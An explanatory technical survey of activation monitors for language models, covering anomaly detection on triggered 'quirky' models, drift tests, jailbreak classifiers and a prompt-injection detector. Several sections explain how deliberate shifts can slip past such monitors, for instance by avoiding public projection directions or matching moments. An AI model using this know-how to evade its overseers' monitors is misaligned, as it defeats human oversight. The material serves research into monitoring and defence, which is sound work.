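Mallen and colleagues' anomaly detector could succeed just by reacting to an unfamiliar name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, repeated the experiment with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each of several tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment,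 and questions about science and cities. When a prompt contained a Bob-like name, the model was supposed to follow a faulty rule, such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high.

The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names, while the test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve new Alice-like names and twelve new Bob-like ones. A detector therefore had to flag the faulty rule without flagging prompts just because their questions were harder or their names were new. The AUROC measures how well it separated the Bob-like test prompts from the Alice-like ones.

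The researchers gave the detectors several kinds of features:

- residual-stream activations;
- sparse-autoencoder units;
- the outputs of a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes the activations into a simpler distribution;
- estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, or a probe's accuracy.

Most scoring rules used only the trusted set. These included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a vector with the density around its neighbors. Three "offline" rules also used the unlabeled test set as a batch.

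The quantum entropy score is one offline rule. It whitens the test vectors with the trusted covariance matrix, as in the largest-eigenvalue test, and finds the direction in which the whitened vectors vary most. The score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which weights all whitened directions equally, and the distance along that one direction.

Example B shows how this could help. The total variance doesn't change, so the Mahalanobis distance separates new vectors from old ones with an AUROC of about 0.50. Distance along the direction that changed gives an AUROC of 0.73. The direction comes from the batch and is then used to score each input.

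Another offline rule, the likelihood ratio, fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data. Apart from constants, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between an input's squared Mahalanobis distances from the two Gaussians. The score therefore uses changes in both the means and the correlations. The researchers had too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix, so they kept only the directions in which the trusted data varied.

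These are the mean AUROC values over all tasks, where a dash means no reported result:

| Score | Features | Uses the test batch | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Activations | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio | Activations | Yes | 0.828 | – |
| Local outlier factor | Activations | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | Activations | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |
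| Mahalanobis, independent features | Sparse units | No | – | 0.729 |
| Number of active units never seen in trusted data | Sparse units | No | – | 0.737 |

Quantum entropy did best on both models, but this doesn't show that the correlations changed. If the test set contains two groups with different means, the distance between those means adds variance. For example, if two groups of equal size each have a variance of 1 and their means are 4 standard deviations apart, the combined variance along the line between the means is 5, even if neither group's correlations change. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors did well mainly where the two groups' means were far apart relative to their spread, so the distance between means probably explains much of quantum entropy's advantage.

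The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With scores combined across layers, quantum entropy separated the groups perfectly in addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition on both models. On questions about city populations, its AUROC was 1.00 on Mistral and 0.54 on Llama. Mistral had barely learned the faulty rule for modular addition, so the perfect score there suggests the detector was responding to something else, possibly the names.

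Llama's average is lower partly because it includes two tasks, the science and hemisphere questions, on which Llama never learned the faulty behavior. The average matches that of all ten tasks in the paper's appendix. Without those two, the quantum entropy average rises from 0.79 to 0.86.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". They think the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but are not yet ready for high-stakes use.

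### Does the full covariance matrix help?

On Llama, the full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.741, against 0.729 for the version that treats features as independent. The comparison is confounded because the full version used activations and the independent version used sparse units. The ranking also depends on how the layers are combined. The table's figures correspond to combining the layers' scores before computing the AUROC. Averaging single-layer AUROCs instead reverses the ranking, with 0.706 for the full version and 0.729 for the independent one. The independent version led on all five arithmetic tasks, and on the other five both versions were close to chance or below it.

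The last row of the table may be more informative. That detector counts the active units that never fired on trusted data. It ignores dependence between units, yet it scored 0.737, and its results across tasks and layers correlated at 0.99 with those of the full Mahalanobis distance. Most of the anomalies these detectors could find were apparently visible in individual units.

### Text embeddings with the center held fixed

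Two studies controlled the shift more carefully, using embeddings, the vectors a text encoder uses to represent whole passages. In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang rearranged the embeddings while keeping their mean exactly the same. Persistent homology links points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance and records when clusters merge and when loops appear or fill in.

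Yang compared eight topological measures with six conventional ones on two datasets and two encoders. The best topological measure, which compares the distances at which clusters merge, reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best conventional method. But conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and every method did moderately well at best when only the writing style changed.

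Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, also held the covariance fixed. He made windows of 200 embeddings less varied, then stretched and shifted them to restore the original mean and covariance matrix exactly. The table gives the range of AUROC values over three encoders:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the covariance matrix | 0.54–0.66 |
| Nearest-neighbor distances | 0.91–0.98 |
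| Total persistence (a topological measure) | 0.93–1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distances | 0.98–1.00 |
| Kurtosis | 1.00 |

Kurtosis in this test is the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance. When the mean and covariance match, the average squared distance also matches, but the spread of the distances can differ. For example, a thin ring and a filled disc can have the same mean and covariance. Every point on the ring is equally far from the center, which gives a kurtosis of 4, compared with 5.33 for the disc. Kaleche also constructs a thick ring with the same kurtosis as the disc, so this test can't distinguish those two shapes.

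MMD's AUROC again depended on the kernel's width. It was 0.60 when the width was the median distance and 1.00 when the width was a quarter of that or less. Differences in kernel width may therefore explain some of the gap that Yang found. In further tests with a small cluster of known radius, the best width was typically about 1.1 times the radius. An engineer could use this ratio to set the width, but would first need some idea of the size of the change.

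Topology also took longer to compute, at 4.6 milliseconds per window, compared with 1.0 for MMD and 0.04 for kurtosis. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, total persistence detected 75 percent of the altered windows, while kurtosis and a well-chosen MMD detected all of them.

Neither study isolates what feature-by-feature tests miss. Yang fixed only the mean, and Kaleche fixed each feature's mean and variance but not the rest of its histogram. Kaleche also didn't check every feature separately, which might have detected the shift.

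### Comparing whole collections of text

Random slices can also compare collections of texts. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, measure how far a language model's output is from real text. Each text is a cloud of activation vectors, one per token, produced by a fixed reference model. The double-sliced distance reduces each cloud to a number:

1. Project the cloud onto a random direction.
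2. Sort the projected values to get their quantile function, which gives the value at each percentile.
3. Multiply this function by a random function and integrate.

Each collection is now a list of numbers, and the method computes the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two lists. It repeats this with many random directions and functions and averages the squared distances. By default, it uses 1,024 directions, 1,024 functions and 5,000 texts per collection.

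In one experiment, Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced a collection of web texts with copies of a single text. The double-sliced distance rose sharply, but average token entropy, a measure of variety within each text, stayed nearly constant. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a reference model predicts the text, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Entropy and perplexity were both averages of scores for individual texts, so neither measured variety between texts.

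The method treats each text as one observation, which helps a monitor because a permutation test can then shuffle whole texts. It also multiplies its distance by the square root of the number of features, but this doesn't undo the dilution from random slices, because the scaling multiplies the noise too. Kornhardt and colleagues didn't test the method as a drift monitor. It can't detect an internal change in the monitored model that leaves the text unchanged, because a separate reference model produces the activations.

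### Rounding noise

Activations can differ between runs even when the model and the prompt are the same. Computers round numbers, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect in three open models with four to eight billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically moved an activation vector by about 1 percent of its length.

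Changing the batch size or number format hardly affected the probes at the prompt, where only 0.076 percent of individual verdicts changed between paired runs. The differences grew once the models began to generate text, because rounding sometimes changed which token came next. By the 20th token, changing the batch size in bfloat16 had altered the generated text in 25 percent of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9 percent of the verdicts at that token changed, compared with 0.15 percent where it hadn't.

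Accuracy and AUROC barely moved, because the changes went equally in both directions. The noise at the prompt also had no consistent direction, so it should largely average out in a batch test of means. At 1 percent of a vector's length, the noise contributes about a ten-thousandth of the squared length, which is tiny next to the fivefold rise in variance in Example B. It could matter more for a Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies noise in directions with little variance. Khatri found that the noise tends to be smaller in those directions, which should limit this effect, but didn't test Mahalanobis scores.

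Nearest-neighbor monitors are more sensitive to numerical differences. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically replaced about 3 percent of a vector's ten nearest neighbors at the prompt and nearly 40 percent by the 20th token. Engineers who use such a monitor should collect the reference and current samples with the same number format and similar batch sizes.

### Which claims have been tested on real activations

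Joint methods work on real language-model activations. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares the activations for a prompt's tokens with those for the response. Its test counts how many prompt vectors have another prompt vector as their nearest neighbor, and it was competitive with kernel and graph-based tests at detecting hallucinations. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* reports a consistent topological signature of prompt injection and backdoor fine-tuning in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. But neither study held the marginals fixed, so a feature-by-feature test might have detected the same changes.

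| Claim | Evidence from real language-model activations | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-by-feature tests miss pure dependence shifts | None | Proof and simulations |
| Random slices dilute coordinated shifts | None | Theory and calculations |
| Using the test batch improves anomaly scores | Yes, in Johnston and colleagues, though probably through shifted means | Calculation for Example B |
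| A full covariance matrix beats independent features | Mixed, and with different features | Mixed results on images and text embeddings |
| Shifts can escape a covariance test | None | Kaleche, with altered text embeddings |
| Co-firing reveals drift that firing rates miss | None | Follows from the definitions |
| Rounding noise rarely changes a probe's verdict on the same text | Yes, in Khatri | – |

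An engineer could easily run the missing experiment by taking recorded activations and shuffling each feature's values separately across inputs. This would remove the dependence between features without changing any feature's histogram. Shuffling only a few features, or only a fraction of the inputs, would produce a weaker shift and show how much dependence must change before each monitor raises an alarm. Real drift may look quite different, so the experiment would measure a monitor's sensitivity but not how often such shifts occur.

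## What a monitor can promise when the shift is deliberate

A shift is deliberate if a person or a training process has shaped it in response to the monitor. Shuffling recorded activations would create a dependence shift, but not a deliberate one, because the shuffling has nothing to do with the monitor under test. Shifts caused by quantization, routine fine-tuning and changes in traffic are usually accidental too. Researchers have used deliberate shifts to defeat activation monitors, including OOD detectors that use the joint distribution.

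Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that ordinary feedback between an algorithm's outputs and its later inputs can undermine the same guarantees. Suppose engineers train several versions of a model and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms. Nobody is trying to deceive the monitor, but the released model's activations now depend on how the monitor works. Its low alarm count is weaker evidence than the same count would be for a model chosen for some other reason.

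### Guarantees that need independence

Woodruff and Zhou illustrate the problem with a classic method for estimating a vector's length. The method gives each entry a random sign, adds up the signed entries and squares the total. Averaged over the random signs, the result is exactly the squared length. For example, a vector of 4,096 entries, each +1 or −1, has a squared length of 4,096. The estimate is 4,096², or about 17 million, if every entry matches its random sign, and 0 if exactly half do. Such coincidences are very rare when the vector is independent of the signs, which is the only case the guarantee covers.

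The same condition applies to statements about random slices. With 4,096 features and 1,000 fixed slices, about 24 percent of the squared length of an unrelated mean shift lies in the space that the slices span, so the slices will show the shift given enough data. But a mean shift can also lie entirely in the other 3,096 dimensions, where it changes none of the slices. An accidental shift has essentially no chance of doing so, but a deliberate one can be chosen to do so if the directions are fixed and public. The slices restrict covariance shifts even less, since they place at most 1,000 constraints on more than eight million distinct entries.

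A permutation test keeps its false-alarm guarantee even when the directions are public, because that guarantee applies when nothing has shifted. Only the claims about the test's power no longer hold.

### Fresh and secret directions

The simplest repair is to draw new directions after collecting the current sample. The shift can't depend on directions that didn't exist when it occurred, so the calculations for accidental shifts apply again. Dilution remains, so 1,000 fresh slices still need about 110,000 vectors in Example B, the pure dependence shift.

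Keeping one set of directions secret gives a weaker guarantee, because anyone who can see the alarms gradually learns about the directions. Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that no fixed set of projections can keep estimating vector lengths accurately when someone chooses enough inputs based on earlier answers.

In *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, Cohen and Stemmer (2026) settled roughly how many inputs that takes. A system with k random projections can safely answer roughly k questions if it uses new projections for every answer. It can answer roughly k² if it reuses them but limits how much each answer reveals. They proved that it cannot do better than k², apart from logarithmic factors, even if it has unlimited computing power and reports only whether a vector is long or short. The theorem requires more than 40 times as many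 features as projections. With 4,096 features and 100 projections, the two figures are about 100 and 10,000 questions, ignoring constants.

The k² method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) uses these techniques to protect the algorithm's random choices instead. The system keeps many independent copies of the estimator and combines their answers so that no single copy has much influence. According to *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025), about √t copies are enough for t questions, or 100 copies for 10,000.

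These results are about length estimation, so the numbers don't apply directly to drift tests. An activation monitor also has an advantage over these systems, which keep only the compressed data. If it can read the full activation vectors, it can draw 1,000 new directions for every batch and then discard them, so no one can predict the next set from past alarms. A trained probe can't do this, because its direction has to separate its training examples.

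A monitor's operator might also keep the data secret. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies tests for a shift in the mean when an attacker has corrupted a small share of the sample. Even after obvious outliers are removed, one corrupted vector can make the sum-of-squares test fail at the sample size it normally needs. Suppose there are 4,096 features, the mean vector has moved by a total of 0.1, and 3 percent of the vectors are corrupt. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible test needs about 11,000 vectors if the corruption was fixed in advance, and 37,000 if the attacker saw the rest of the sample first. Hiding the data therefore helps in principle, but the paper also gives evidence that any computationally efficient test needs the larger number in both cases, which would remove the benefit in practice.

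### A limit on every test

Some shifts are too small for any test to detect reliably with the data available, however much the engineers know and however long they compute. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a test on n vectors, the event is "this sample raises an alarm". Its probability is the false-alarm rate if nothing has shifted and the power if something has. Therefore

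power ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P_Rⁿ, P_Cⁿ),

where P_Rⁿ and P_Cⁿ are the distributions of n independent vectors from the reference and current distributions. Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence*, state the equivalent result that the best test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to exactly 1 − TV.

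For example, suppose the monitor has 1,000 vectors and the only change is that one Gaussian feature's mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations. The distance is 0.25, so no test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate can have power above 30 percent. The best test at that rate reaches only about 16 percent, because the limit is exact only at a higher false-alarm rate.

How quickly the distance grows with the number of vectors, n, depends on the kind of shift. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distance grows at least about as fast as √n and at most about as fast as n, until it nears its maximum of 1. For example, two shifts can both have a distance of 0.0001 for a single vector. In one, a vector that never occurs in the reference appears once in 10,000 inputs on average. In the other, the mean of every vector moves by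 0.00025 standard deviations. After 10,000 vectors, the distance is 0.63 for the rare vector and 0.01 for the small movement.

The same inequality limits what an undetectable shift can do. If the monitor reads a whole layer for every token, those activations determine the rest of the model's output, apart from random sampling. The probability of any resulting outcome can then change by no more than the total variation distance between the normal and shifted activations. If that distance is 0.01 for a day's inputs, the chance of at least one harmful answer that day can rise by at most one percentage point. This guarantee covers only shifts that are small in total variation. A larger shift can go unnoticed if the monitor's test is far from the best possible one.

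### Large differences that efficient tests miss

Finding the best possible test can take an impractical amount of computation. In the earlier example of 4,096 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, suppose the current sample differs only along one unknown direction, where its values are no longer Gaussian. Detecting that such a direction exists, or finding it, is called non-Gaussian component analysis.

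The problem is hardest when the new distribution matches the bell curve's first few moments (the mean, average square, average cube and so on). Suppose the values along the hidden direction are 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The first five moments are then exactly those of a standard bell curve, so every average product of up to five features stays the same, including the means and covariances. The largest-eigenvalue test, the Fréchet distance and the kurtosis test that worked so well on Kaleche's text embeddings therefore can't detect the shift. Yet an engineer who knew the direction could identify the change from a single vector.

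*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under mild conditions, a test can detect a shift in an unknown direction using a number of vectors proportional to the number of features, d. The test could try every direction in a fine grid, but the size of that grid grows exponentially with d.

They then consider a broad family of faster tests, which compute a low-degree polynomial of the data and compare it with a threshold. If the first m moments match and there are fewer than about d^(m/4) vectors, no test in this family has a detection rate more than 11 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. With 4,096 features and eight matching moments, d^(m/4) is about 17 million. The theorem is about very large d, so this figure indicates only the scale. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*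 (2024) proves a similar barrier for another powerful family of algorithms.

These results rule out families of tests, but a test outside them can sometimes succeed. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) presents an efficient algorithm for hidden distributions that take only a few exact values, like the one with 0 and ±√3. It uses 2d vectors, or 8,192 here, but it works only if any noise in those values is exponentially small in d. Ordinary rounding of activations is far coarser, so the algorithm is unlikely to help a monitor.

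The search for the slice that changed most has the same difficulty. In *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) study pairs of distributions that differ only within a few directions. A perfect search over projections can estimate the distance between them from a number of vectors polynomial in d. They prove that algorithms that work only through estimated averages need resources exponential in d, and they conjecture that every efficient method suffers from exponential dependence on d.

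The hidden-direction problem is a worst case, since real activations aren't exactly Gaussian and a real change to a network would probably leave other traces. It still means that the guarantee for an efficient monitor should cover specified kinds of shift, such as a given rise in variance along some direction, rather than every shift above a certain size.

### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

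One practical response is to combine monitors that make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

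0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month of testing on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier version that ran a full classifier on every query. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

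Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning a strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No strategy worked on all eight. That is 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation.

The improvement in that rate is less certain than it looks. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The researchers also changed some of the questions and the rewards between the two tests. The results do show that many motivated people found the system hard to beat, but they don't show how much a more capable attacker could do. The second stage also can't correct the probe's misses, because it receives only what the probe passes on.

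### A proved radius

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives both a proof and test results for AEGIS, a monitor designed to detect malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other material that a language model reads. At each of several middle layers, AEGIS projects the activation vector onto one direction to get a score. The direction is chosen to separate instructions from ordinary text after adjusting for the correlations among instructions. In the version covered by the proof, the monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold in at least Γ layers.

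For an input that the monitor accepts, a layer's margin is the distance from its score to its threshold. Because the direction has length 1, changing the activation vector by a distance r can raise the score by at most r. Suppose three layers have margins of 1, 2 and 4, and an alarm takes two votes. A change shorter than 2 can flip only the first layer, so it can't cause an alarm. If an alarm takes Γ votes, the guaranteed radius is the Γ-th smallest margin. Chen and colleagues call this radius exact, but their proof shows only that no shorter change can cause an alarm. If the layers' directions differ, a single change may have to be longer than this radius to flip enough of them.

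The proof therefore protects safe inputs from becoming false alarms under small disturbances such as rounding noise. It doesn't show that the monitor will detect an attack. Similar algebra would give a radius for attacks the monitor already flags, but not for attacks it misses from the start. A bound on activations doesn't directly limit what someone can do with text, because a small edit may move the activations a long way. As it stands, the proof also doesn't apply to the default version of AEGIS, which adds the layers' scores instead of counting votes.

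A second theorem bounds the false-alarm rate by assuming that the layers' errors are independent, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Even if it is, the bound is weak when there are only a few layers. For a majority vote of three layers, each with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the bound is about 15 percent, which is higher than the rate for a single layer.

AEGIS did much better in tests. On a model with four billion parameters, it missed at most 0.21 percent of any of the eight kinds of attack tested and raised false alarms on 2.9 percent of harmless inputs. (The false alarm rate is 0.29 percent in the paper's text but consistently 2.9 in its results table.) However, the training data included examples of two of the eight kinds, and all the attacks used standard settings that were not adapted to AEGIS.
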